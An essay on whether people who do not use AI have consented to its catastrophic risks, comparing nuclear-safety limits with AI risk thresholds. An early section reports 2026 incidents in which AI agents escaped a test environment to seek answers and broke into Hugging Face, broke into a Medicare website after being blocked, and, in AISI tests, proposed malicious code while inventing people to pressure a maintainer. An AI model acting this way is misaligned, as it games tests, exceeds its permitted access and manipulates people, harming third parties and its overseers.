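AI use has grown since Microsoft made its estimate, but even if the share of people using AI had doubled, about 5.5 billion people would still not use it. The estimate is rough because Microsoft sells AI and had to base much of the figure on its own data. Counting only ChatGPT users gives an even larger number of non-users, since OpenAI claimed 800 million weekly users in October 2025, or about a tenth of humanity.

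Most people who don't use AI have not refused it in any meaningful sense. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimated that 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025, and other non-users are small children. Some people use AI without knowing it, for example when a bank runs their application through a model. Counting them as users would shrink the group of non-users, but it would not mean that they had agreed to anything.

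### Outsiders affected in 2026

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents affected organisations and people who had no part in what the agents were doing. The best documented began at OpenAI and ended at Hugging Face, a company whose platform lets people share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on 16 July that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of the company's infrastructure and gained access to some internal datasets and credentials. The company did not yet know whose model was responsible.

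Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said that its own models had carried out the intrusion at Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking ability. The models had got out of a restricted environment and onto the internet, and OpenAI's preliminary account was that they had been looking for the answers to the test. One was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform, but it was still checking whether the intruders had reached customers' data.

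Hugging Face is an imperfect example of a third party because it is itself an AI business and used AI to investigate the attack. Services Australia, the government agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, is a clearer example. In June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine broke into the agency's Medicare statistics website after the site blocked its access to some information. In a notification quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI told the government that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records.

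The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the breach's impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. More seriously, OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August but did not email the agency until 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters he was deeply disappointed by the delay, according to the Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). At a parliamentary hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* also reports that the company has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about similar incidents.

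The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British public body, tests advanced models for the government. Its *Incident Report* describes a test of hacking ability that it ran 122 times in July. In 10 of those runs, AI agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent proposed malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm in the outside world.

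AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the models' safeguards. It says it had judged this trade-off acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit the judgment quickly enough. The maintainer had no part in this decision about how much risk to tolerate, and would have received the same messages even if he or she had stopped using AI years before.

Volunteers on a German wiki had a similar experience earlier in the year, when OpenAI's agents took it over as a message board. After a Reuters report, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used wikis in this way, according to the news agency's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026).

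In these cases, AI agents exposed third parties to risk without any customer misusing a product. The agents were doing tests or research for the organisations that operated them. Nobody died, and the cases don't give a probability of catastrophe. AISI's 10 runs out of 122 should not be read as an 8 per cent risk outside that test, because the task was very hard, some of the instructions wrongly implied that the agents couldn't solve it by the intended route, and AISI cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

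OpenAI's figure of a hundred or so organisations is no easier to interpret. The review that uncovered the Medicare breach covered billions of test and training runs, so the rate per run may be tiny. However, the company had not finished the review, and some runs can do far more damage than others. Neither the small intrusions nor any low rate of them shows how likely a catastrophe is. The intrusions are better evidence about controls, since the people in charge were wrong about what their agents would do.

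### What surveys say about accepting AI risk

Most surveys on catastrophic AI risk ask people how likely it is, not how much of it they would accept. For example, British respondents to a poll by the research company Public First put the chance of extinction from AI at 9 per cent, according to *Polls and surveys*, a list from PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development. Someone who gives that answer might accept a 9 per cent risk, or might think that one in a million is too high.

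The audience at a 2026 event at Harvard University gave much higher estimates. Before the event, the median respondent chose the range from 40 to 60 per cent for AI-caused extinction or severe disempowerment. People who attend an event about existential risk are not a representative sample of the public, and the question differed slightly from the one put to AI researchers. If the respondents meant their answers, they presumably carried on with their lives while believing the risk was about 50 per cent. It would be absurd to infer that they accepted that risk, because they had nowhere to go to escape it.

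*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) came a little closer to asking about acceptance. Its respondents used a slider to give the likelihood that AI would lead to human extinction "in the next decade or two", then chose whether to accelerate AI progress, maintain its current rate, slow it down or pause it indefinitely. A person might want to slow AI down because of extinction, lost jobs or faked videos, so the choice doesn't show how much of any one risk they would tolerate. The slider also moved in steps of 1 per cent, so it could not distinguish an estimate of 1 in a million from one of 1 in 1,000, although safety rules treat those two risks very differently.

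Experts have said more about how to set a limit than about what the limit should be. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) was conducted by researchers at Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI. They invited 379 experts in autumn 2024, and 166 took part, though not all of them answered every question. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

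| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |
| Revealed preferences about everyday risks should determine risk thresholds | −0.02 |
| Expert opinion should determine risk thresholds | 0.63 |
| Thresholds in other safety-critical industries should guide those for AI | 0.61 |
| The public should have input | 0.66 |
| The people most affected should have input | 1.04 |
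| AI companies should have input | 1.12 |

The second statement essentially applies Starr's method to AI, and the experts' average rating of it was near zero, or neutral. Many of them probably had no strong opinion, rather than opposing views that averaged out, because the statement was not among the five on which they disagreed most.

The experts' support for input from the people most affected is much weaker than requiring their consent. The experts were about as keen to hear from AI companies, and providing input doesn't give a company a veto. Some participants also doubted that affected people knew enough about the technology to contribute much. Affected people may not know enough to help design a technical test, but they don't need to understand how a model works to say whether they would accept a 1 per cent chance of dying from it.

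The accompanying public consultation drew 45 participants, at least three of whom had also taken part in the expert survey, and was not a poll of the public. All but one had to log in to comment on the OECD's website. The organisers asked about useful publications, kinds of threshold and requirements for systems that exceed them. Eight participants mentioned consulting the public. Schuett and colleagues therefore provide evidence about who experts think should be consulted, but not about how much risk anyone has accepted.

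### How safe a self-driving car must be

In a study published in 2019, Peng Liu and colleagues asked roughly 500 people in China whether they would accept stated death rates for either human-driven or self-driving vehicles. The researchers concluded that people would tolerate self-driving cars only if the cars were four to five times as safe as human drivers.

Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan reported in 2021 that Americans also wanted self-driving cars to be much safer than the average driver, partly because people considered themselves better drivers than average. Someone who thinks she is twice as safe as other drivers would, by her own estimate, face more risk if she switched to a self-driving car that was only slightly safer than they are.

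The factor of four or five is much smaller than Starr's thousand, but it compares human drivers with self-driving cars, not voluntary with involuntary risk. The comparison doesn't distinguish passengers who ordered the car from pedestrians. New technology, loss of control and uncertainty about whom to blame could each lead people to demand extra safety. Car crashes also kill a few people at a time, so the result is a poor guide to what people would demand of a technology that could kill everyone.

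### Polls on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do so safely and controllably, as well as "strong public buy-in". The second condition makes public agreement a separate requirement from safety, so the public could still refuse even if scientists were satisfied.

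The institute published a poll of 2,000 American adults alongside it. Sixty-four per cent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development. The institute wants a ban, and the poll's wording probably favoured that position, since "proven safe" sounds reasonable and "unregulated" sounds reckless. The 64 per cent also combines people who would accept the technology under some conditions with people who never would.

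Still, only an enormous wording effect could turn 5 per cent into a majority. The poll is decent evidence that Americans had not enthusiastically agreed to the race as it stood. It is much weaker evidence of what they would accept, because hardly anything is "proven safe" in the sense of having no risk. A respondent who demands proof might accept a risk of one in a million, or whatever number most scientists endorsed. The statement also doesn't specify whether "strong" buy-in means 51 or 90 per cent, or which public has to give it.

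No study appears to have varied voluntariness for AI risk while holding the probability of death and the benefits constant. This would be fairly easy to do for product risks. Researchers could describe a medical AI with a fixed chance of a fatal error, and tell half the respondents that they had chosen it and the other half that their hospital used it on everyone. They would then compare the highest error rates the two groups accepted.

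Extinction is harder to study this way, because nobody can choose that risk for themselves alone. Researchers could instead vary how a society came to face the risk. One group of participants might read that a majority had approved it in a referendum, and another that three companies had decided among themselves to take it. This would at least show whether people care about collective agreement when individual agreement is impossible.

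### Have societies agreed on everyone's behalf?

Governments could stop or slow the development of advanced AI, but they have mostly chosen to regulate it. In 2023, twenty-eight governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, recognising an urgent need to understand and manage the potential risks. The European Union passed a law that places special duties on developers of the largest models but does not ban those models. Voters who dislike these decisions can elect somebody else. Defenders of this approach can also point out that a ban would harm people who never agreed to it, for example by delaying cures for diseases.

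This is a reasonable argument for the ordinary risks of AI within a democracy. If a parliament debates self-driving taxis and permits them, a pedestrian who voted the other way has lost fairly, provided her own risk remains small. The argument is much weaker for catastrophic risk. Few voters choose a government mainly for its AI policy, and a legislature that has not acted has not necessarily approved anything, since it may have been busy, divided or badly informed. The Australian government couldn't have approved the intrusion into its own website, because nobody told it about the intrusion for almost three months.

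Most people also can't vote in the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are based. Americans make up about 4 per cent of the world's population, so even if all of them had voted for the race to superintelligence, the other 96 per cent would have had no vote on a risk to their lives. China also has leading developers, but its citizens can't vote its government out. An international treaty might come closer to collective agreement, though people in undemocratic countries would still be represented by rulers they didn't choose.

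The other possible form of agreement is using or buying AI. Hundreds of millions of people use AI every week and many pay for it, which is good evidence that they find it useful. If they also know that its developers talk openly about extinction, one could say that they have weighed the risk and accepted it.

But no user faces that choice. A subscription buys help with emails or code, and cancelling it would not change the risk of catastrophe, so even someone who thought the whole enterprise was insane might sensibly keep paying. A user's purchase is evidence of what the product is worth to her, but not of how much extinction risk she would accept in return. It is also no evidence of what people who buy nothing would accept. The research prototype involved in the attack on Hugging Face was never on sale, so nobody could have refused to buy it.

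## Should non-users of AI be protected by a public-facility standard?

British regulators limit the risk that a nuclear plant may impose on its neighbours, whether or not those neighbours use its electricity. The argument for protecting people who don't use AI in the same way has four premises:

1. People who don't use AI bear some of the catastrophic risk from it.
2. They have not agreed to bear it.
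3. Regulators set strict limits on other serious hazards that companies impose on the public.
4. AI does not differ from those hazards in any way that would justify weaker protection.

If all four are true, regulators should limit AI's risk to non-users about as strictly as they limit a nuclear plant's risk to the people around it.

The premises that non-users bear the risk and that regulators limit other hazards are factual. The premise that non-users have not agreed to the risk is partly ethical, since it depends on what counts as agreement. The premise that AI deserves no special leniency is mainly ethical, and most objections are to this premise. Someone could also consistently accept that the cases are alike and conclude that nuclear rules are too strict.

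None of the premises depends on Starr's factor of a thousand, which would affect only the limit for participants. Under HSE's public limit, non-users would have a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year whether participants could accept a thousand times as much risk (1 in 10 a year) or no more than anyone else.

A public-facility standard for non-users would give users the same protection, at least against extinction. If one event would kill everybody, nobody can hold the risk to non-users at 1 in 10,000 while users face 1 in 1,000.

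### Who has proposed a number

Hardly anyone has proposed a numerical limit on catastrophic AI risk. The usual starting point is *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI. The paper distinguishes a risk threshold, which limits how likely a harm of a given size may be, from a capability threshold, which describes an ability that triggers extra safeguards. For example, a risk threshold might forbid a release that raises the yearly chance of a biological attack by more than 0.01 percentage points, while a capability threshold might be the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon.

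Koessler and colleagues want companies to define risk thresholds and use them to help set capability thresholds. Companies would base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, because they can test a system's capabilities much more reliably than they can estimate the harm it will cause. Koessler and colleagues leave the acceptable level of risk open. They want a limit mainly because AI companies' decisions can harm the rest of society, and for the same reason they think regulators have a better claim than companies to set it. They mention consent only in a list of other possible criteria, which also includes using the best available technology.

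*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a risk limit: at most a 10 per cent chance a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The figure is only an illustration, and it would be a mistake to quote it as a proposal, since it would permit a 65 per cent chance of at least one such attack over ten years. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the real figure through democratically legitimate processes. Until then, they want companies to justify any significant departure from the norms of other industries, which comes close to the premise that AI deserves no special leniency.

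In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) are mainly concerned with uncertainty. They cover eight categories of harm, from weapons to discrimination, and want regulators and companies to adopt "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety when data are scarce. They offer a template for setting limits but explicitly decline to draw red lines.

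Starr himself appears in Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, though not for his thousandfold ratio. Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, cite his view that in a democracy a technologist's job ends with measuring the risk, and that elected institutions should decide how much of it to accept. They accuse AI companies and safety organisations of taking over that decision. They also quote his recommendation that the risk from nuclear power should be at most about 1 in 10,000 a year for each person, which he thought was similar to the routine risks of living. That matches HSE's public limit. (The quotation gives his lower design target both as 1 in 100 million and as 0.1 deaths per million people, which is 1 in 10 million, so one of the two is wrong.)

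Khlaaf and Myers West call extinction from AI speculative. They are concerned with AI failures in weapons and infrastructure, and want such systems to meet the standards that already apply there. But their argument about who should decide applies to any serious risk to the public, including extinction, and it would hold equally well if Starr's ratio had been ten.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, does propose a number for extinction. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he reasons that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is 1 in 10 million a year, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He concludes that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow. This implies a present risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year, since

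1/1,000 ÷ 1/100,000,000 = 100,000.

Russell's starting point is uncertain. Tanit Koch, a columnist for The New World, reports his figure for an acceptable meltdown as 1 in a million a year, which is ten times higher. The American limit for damage to a reactor core is higher still, at 1 in 10,000. Applying Russell's proportions to that limit gives an acceptable extinction risk of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million. The proportions are also hard to defend as more than a rough guess. Russell makes extinction 10 to 100 times less acceptable than a meltdown, although it would kill about 820,000 times as many people as a meltdown that killed 10,000.

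The number comes from the scale of the harm, but Russell also comes closer than the others to an argument from consent. He told the news agency AFP that governments were letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", according to Business Recorder's *AI ‘arms race’ risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*. It is foolish to play Russian roulette with one's own life but criminal to play it with a stranger's, even though the odds are the same. The difference must come from whose life it is and whether that person agreed.

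### What the European code and the companies require

The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to apply criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). The criteria must include a safety margin in case tests miss something, a model improves after its assessment or people get round its safeguards. Developers must also give their reasons for going ahead with a release.

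However, the code lets developers express their estimates in words. A company may call a risk "moderate", or combine "unlikely" with "high impact", without giving any person's chance of dying. A member of the public can't learn from these words what yearly risk an AI developer may impose on her. HSE, by contrast, can tell a plant's owner that the resident of the nearest house has a 1 in 5,000 chance of being killed by the plant each year, and that this is twice the limit.

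Companies' own rules are based mostly on what their models can do. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares how three leading developers handle the risk of cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework has a threshold for models that give enough help with major attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". OpenAI's April 2025 framework rates a model "High" if it can, for example, automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Anthropic's February 2026 policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, although the company still tests its models for the ability.

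None of these thresholds includes a probability of death for anyone, user or not. Companies also promise to act if a model gives "meaningful uplift" to someone building a biological weapon. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, similarly criticizes this threshold as too vague to enforce consistently, though it addresses the right concern.

A capability threshold is like a rule on how much explosive a factory may store. The rule is useful because an inspector can check the storeroom far more easily than she can estimate the risk to the neighbours. But someone has to work out in advance how much explosive would endanger the nearest house, and AI developers have mostly not done the equivalent calculation. Ziosi and colleagues add that company thresholds often have no safety margin.

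Legislators have defined the size of a catastrophe more precisely than its acceptable probability. According to Anterola and colleagues, laws in California and New York define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Companies must mitigate such risks, but the definition doesn't establish whether a remaining chance of 1 in 100 is acceptable.

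### A 1 per cent risk over ten years

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, spread evenly over the period. If p is the yearly probability, the chance of surviving all ten years is (1 − p)^10, so

(1 − p)^10 = 0.99

p = about 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

Because the event would kill everyone, its yearly probability is also each person's yearly risk of dying from it. That risk is ten times HSE's limit for the public and equal to its limit for workers. AI therefore exceeds the public limit if non-users count as members of the public, and would only just meet the workers' limit if they somehow counted as participants.

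The table gives the verdicts for other probabilities.

| Chance of extinction in ten years | Each person's yearly risk | Under the worker limit (1 in 1,000) | Under the public limit (1 in 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 195 | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | At the limit | Unacceptable |
| 0.5% | 1 in 2,000 | Tolerable, if reduced as far as practicable | Unacceptable |
| 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 | Tolerable, if reduced as far as practicable | At the limit |
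| 0.01% | 1 in 100,000 | Tolerable, if reduced as far as practicable | Tolerable, if reduced as far as practicable |

How non-users are classified affects whether the risk is tolerable only if the ten-year risk is between 0.1 and 1 per cent. Someone who believes it is 5 per cent should want developers to stop even if everyone on Earth had agreed to the kind of risk a miner takes, but at 0.01 per cent they could find the risk tolerable under the individual limit even though nobody consented.

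Published guesses of AI risk fall above or below the worker limit, depending on the period assumed. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 5 per cent for extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. If we treat the whole 5 per cent as a risk of death and spread it over a century, it comes to about 1 in 2,000 a year. That is between the worker and public limits, so the classification of non-users decides whether the risk is tolerable. Spread over a decade, the risk is far above both limits. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put the chance of AI causing catastrophic harm to humanity at 10 per cent, according to *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*. Over a century, that is about 1 in 950 a year, almost exactly the worker limit. Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave 25 per cent, which exceeds the worker limit even over a century.

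### Can anyone estimate the probability?

These figures are opinions, and a critic can fairly reply that nobody knows how to measure the probability of an event that has never happened. Koessler and colleagues regard this as the main argument against risk thresholds. There are few past incidents to learn from, engineers don't understand well why AI systems fail, and companies and governments each have information the other lacks.

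Breaking the event into steps doesn't remove the difficulty. Anterola and colleagues use this method for cyberattacks, multiplying the probabilities that each stage of an attack succeeds once the previous stages have succeeded. Suppose that an AI catastrophe required ten such steps in one year. If an analyst gives each step a 50 per cent chance, the answer is

0.5^10 = 1 in 1,024,

but if she gives each step 40 per cent, it is

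0.4^10 = 1 in 9,537.

Few people could say whether 40 or 50 per cent is the better guess, yet choosing between them moves the result from roughly the worker limit to roughly the public limit. A company with billions of dollars at stake has a reason to prefer 40. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking a different assessor about each step, so that none of them can tell which answer would get the product approved. This would reduce the temptation to cheat, but the estimates would be just as uncertain.

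For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too thin to support any numerical threshold. A threshold for extinction risk must be even harder to support, because extinction could happen in ways that nobody has thought of. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated a 90 per cent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat, according to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). A method that gives one researcher 90 per cent and another a tiny fraction of a per cent cannot support a precise rule.

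Still, a regulator applying a limit only needs to know whether the risk is clearly below 1 in 10,000 a year, not its exact probability. If a company asked to open a reactor and admitted that it didn't know whether the risk was 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, she would refuse, and the company could hardly complain that its own ignorance made the limit unfair. Russell takes this view of AI in a statement on US senator Chuck Schumer's website, where he argues that developers should have to demonstrate rigorously to regulators that their systems are safe.

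Supporters of this reply should acknowledge that if nobody can show that an advanced system is below the risk limit, putting the burden of proof on the developer amounts to a ban until somebody can. That may be justified, but it demands much more than "treat AI like a nuclear plant" suggests, because nuclear engineers can test pumps and valves and look up how often they have failed. A less drastic option is for a regulator to follow Koessler and colleagues and use a rough risk limit to decide which capabilities call for a halt. The regulator would then enforce limits on capabilities, which it can test, and the risk limit would be the reason for choosing them.

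### Benefits to people who don't use AI

A person can benefit from AI without using it. If a laboratory uses AI to find a malaria vaccine, the vaccine may save a child who has never seen a computer. According to this objection, non-users are unlike people who live beside a factory and get only smoke.

But the people around a nuclear plant also benefit from its electricity, and HSE's limit applies to them anyway. Koessler and colleagues explain that the usual practice is to consider the benefits when setting the limit, not each time a company approaches it. Otherwise every operator above the limit would argue its product was unusually valuable.

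This leaves room to argue that AI's benefits justify a higher limit from the start. If regulators thought AI was valuable enough for a limit ten times higher than a power station's, the 1 per cent example would pass. To support this, a developer would have to show that the benefits reach the people at risk. A billion dollars of profit in California doesn't benefit a farmer in Malawi who faces the same 1 in 1,000 risk as the shareholders. Koessler and colleagues also warn against using company revenue to measure AI's benefits, as maritime regulators have done for aviation, because revenue can leave out fundamental scientific advances and so could make the limit too strict.

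The benefits would also have to depend on the dangerous systems. If a narrower and safer model could find the vaccine, the vaccine is no reason to tolerate the risk from superintelligence.

### The cost of waiting

Delaying AI can also kill people. Everyone already risks dying from disease, accidents or ageing. If AI could prevent many of these deaths, a regulator who holds it back leaves people exposed to those risks, and non-users didn't agree to that either.

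HSE puts the average annual risk of death from all causes at 1 in 97. At that rate, about 10 per cent of a population would die over ten years. If waiting ten years would eliminate the 1 per cent risk of extinction, AI would have to be able to prevent about a tenth of all deaths during those years, starting on the first day, for the delay to cause as many deaths as it prevented.

Counting years of life strengthens the case for delay, because most people who die of disease are old and extinction would also kill the young. If, for illustration, a prevented death adds 10 years of life on average and extinction would take 40 from the average person, AI would have to prevent almost four deaths in ten to break even. This calculation still leaves out everyone who would have been born later.

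The result could be reversed if the delay improved safety only slightly. Suppose waiting ten years reduced the risk only from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent. If AI could have prevented about one in a hundred of the deaths in those years, the delay would lose more lives than it saved. Advanced AI might also reduce other catastrophic risks, for example by spotting a new pandemic early, and a fair calculation would subtract those reductions from the risk AI adds. The objection is therefore a good reason to ask how developers and governments would use the time, but it does little to justify having no limit.

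People would also disagree about the bargain for reasons that an average cannot capture. A woman with a fatal illness might gladly accept a 1 per cent risk of extinction in return for a modest chance of a cure, while her healthy neighbour might be horrified. In ordinary medicine, the patient can take an experimental drug without giving any to the neighbour, but nobody can confine the risk of extinction to the people who accept it. A limit strict enough to protect the neighbour would therefore frustrate the patient. The ethical case for limiting imposed risk favours the neighbour, because the patient has no right to save herself by putting another person's life in serious danger.

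### If only one developer stops

An AI company can argue that its own restraint would achieve nothing, because a competitor would build the same system a few months later. Anterola and colleagues collect several companies' versions of this argument. Anthropic describes safety as "a collective action problem". Google DeepMind expects its framework to be effective for society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. OpenAI accounts for other developers' behaviour through "marginal risk", the risk that its model adds to what would exist anyway.

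Marginal risk can make a danger disappear on paper. Imagine three companies, each of which would build the same system if the others did not, and suppose that its existence creates a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year. Each company compares the world in which it goes ahead with the world in which only its rivals do. The risk is 1 in 1,000 in both, so each company adds nothing:

0 + 0 + 0 = 0.

The public faces a risk of 1 in 1,000. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies take competitors' future systems into account, they could all end up behaving recklessly, in part because each expects the others to.

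A regulator can avoid this by limiting the total risk and dividing it among the companies. Koessler and colleagues describe how American space regulators did something similar for different dangers from the same rocket, replacing separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, poisonous gas and blast with a combined limit of 1 in 10,000. For AI, a total limit of 1 in 10,000 a year could become 1 in 50,000 for each of five developers. The division would be crude, because one company's discoveries soon help the others, but each company would at least have to account for its share of the risk.

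The objection is much harder to answer when developers compete across borders. Suppose a careful developer creates a risk of 2 in 10,000 a year and its government makes it stop. Its customers and engineers move to a careless foreign competitor, and the risk rises to 10 in 10,000. Non-users everywhere are worse off, including those in the country that passed the law. Nobody can say in advance that this would happen, since the careful developer may have been pushing the technology forward, and stopping it could slow everybody down.

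This is a good reason for the countries that host the leading developers to act together, and perhaps for one of them to hesitate before acting alone. It doesn't make the risk fair to the people who bear it. If ten factories poison a river, and closing only one of them would not make the water safe, the people downstream still have a complaint against all ten.

### An individual limit for a risk to everyone

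HSE's limit protects a plant's worst-placed neighbour, and most people face much less risk than that. With extinction, everyone is the worst-placed person. If the whole world faced a risk exactly at the limit, the expected toll would be

8,200,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 820,000 deaths a year.

No regulator designed the individual limit for an event that would kill everyone at once and leave nobody to recover. Even at HSE's "broadly acceptable" level of 1 in a million a year, the expected toll would be 8,200 deaths a year. The limit is therefore too lax for this purpose, so opponents of regulation who raise this objection are in effect arguing for a stricter limit.

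ONR's stricter limit for accidents that kill 100 or more people is a better fit. An extinction risk of 1 in 1,000 a year is a hundred times that limit. Because the limit counts workers and the public together, classifying non-users as participants would not change the result.

It is much less clear how far to go beyond that. Regulators disagree even about accidents that kill 1,000 people. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the annual probability regulators accept for such an accident ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. The highest figure is for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, and the lowest is for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland.

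Some formulas give absurd results when applied to extinction. The Dutch nuclear regulator allows an accident that kills 10 × N people a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 divided by N². For 1,000 deaths, N is 100 and the limit is 1 in a billion. For 8.2 billion deaths, N is 820 million and the limit is about

0.00001 ÷ 820,000,000² = 1.5 × 10⁻²³,

or once in 67 billion trillion years. No one could ever show that any technology met this, and the regulator obviously never meant the formula for the end of the world.

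Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion is at least a usable order of magnitude. NDTV reports that he has also asked governments to set acceptable levels of risk "for each type of consequence", which would allow one limit for a failed power grid and a far stricter one for extinction. The exact number matters less while the guesses of AI researchers and company heads are so far above all of these limits.

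### A limit on added risk

Regulators could limit how much risk each new AI system adds, rather than the total risk. Koessler and colleagues think this usually makes sense for dangers that existed before AI. Criminals attacked computers long before chatbots existed, so it would be unfair to blame a developer for all such attacks. They advise measuring the increase in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks would mean far more deaths than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from sharks.

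The method depends on what one compares the new system with. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers use human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or competitors' models. They repeat a warning about a "boiling frog" effect, in which the total risk rises without anyone noticing. If a rule let each model add 1 in 10,000 to the annual risk from the model before it, the total could reach 1 in 1,000 a year after ten releases, even though every release obeyed the rule.

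A fixed comparison with a world without advanced AI would prevent this. The risk of an AI system escaping human control is zero in that world, so the added risk equals the total risk and the public limit applies as before. A limit on added risk is therefore a sensible way to handle AI-assisted crime, but it leaves open how much extinction risk to allow.

### A duty to reduce the risk

Regulators could also require developers to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, without setting a maximum. A developer would have to adopt every known safeguard unless its cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This avoids some of the difficulty of estimating risk, because an inspector can often tell that a safeguard is cheap and useful without knowing the total risk.

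The duty could be very demanding. At £2 million per death prevented, halving a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 1,000 would be worth

8,200,000,000 × 1/2,000 × £2,000,000 = £8.2 trillion a year.

That calculation applies a British value to the whole world, including people too poor to pay anything close to it. But even a hundredth of the sum, £82 billion a year, would pay for a lot of safety research. That amount would also make a long delay look practicable, if waiting counts as a safeguard.

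If waiting doesn't count, the duty could require very little. Campos and colleagues observe that developers have few ways to limit the most serious risks. A company could use all of them, satisfy an inspector, and still impose a 5 per cent risk of extinction because nobody knew how to reduce it further. A nuclear plant in that position would be above HSE's limit and would have to close or change. The duty works well in Britain because a maximum level of risk also applies, and it would be a poor substitute for that maximum.

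### Collective authorisation

A legislature or an international body could set a limit on catastrophic risk and license developers who stay within it. According to the news site AInauten, Russell called in a June 2026 article for licences and minimum safety standards before companies build or release the most advanced systems, like those for aircraft and nuclear power. A licensing body could still refuse an application whose estimated risk was below the limit, for instance because the benefits were trivial.

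Every voter bears a risk of extinction from AI, so a majority that authorises it has a strong reason to take it seriously. That reason is missing when a town votes to put a dangerous plant beside a few of its residents, because most voters are not exposed to the danger. People who vote against the AI risk still face a danger they refused.

The advantage does not extend to people in other countries, who would face the same risk without a vote. A treaty among the countries with leading developers would still leave out most of the world's governments.

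These gaps matter much less if the body can only make the limit stricter. If the limit is 1 in 100,000, the body can vote to lower it to 1 in a million without reducing the protection of people who were absent. Raising it to 1 in 1,000 would require their agreement, which no existing institution can give for them.
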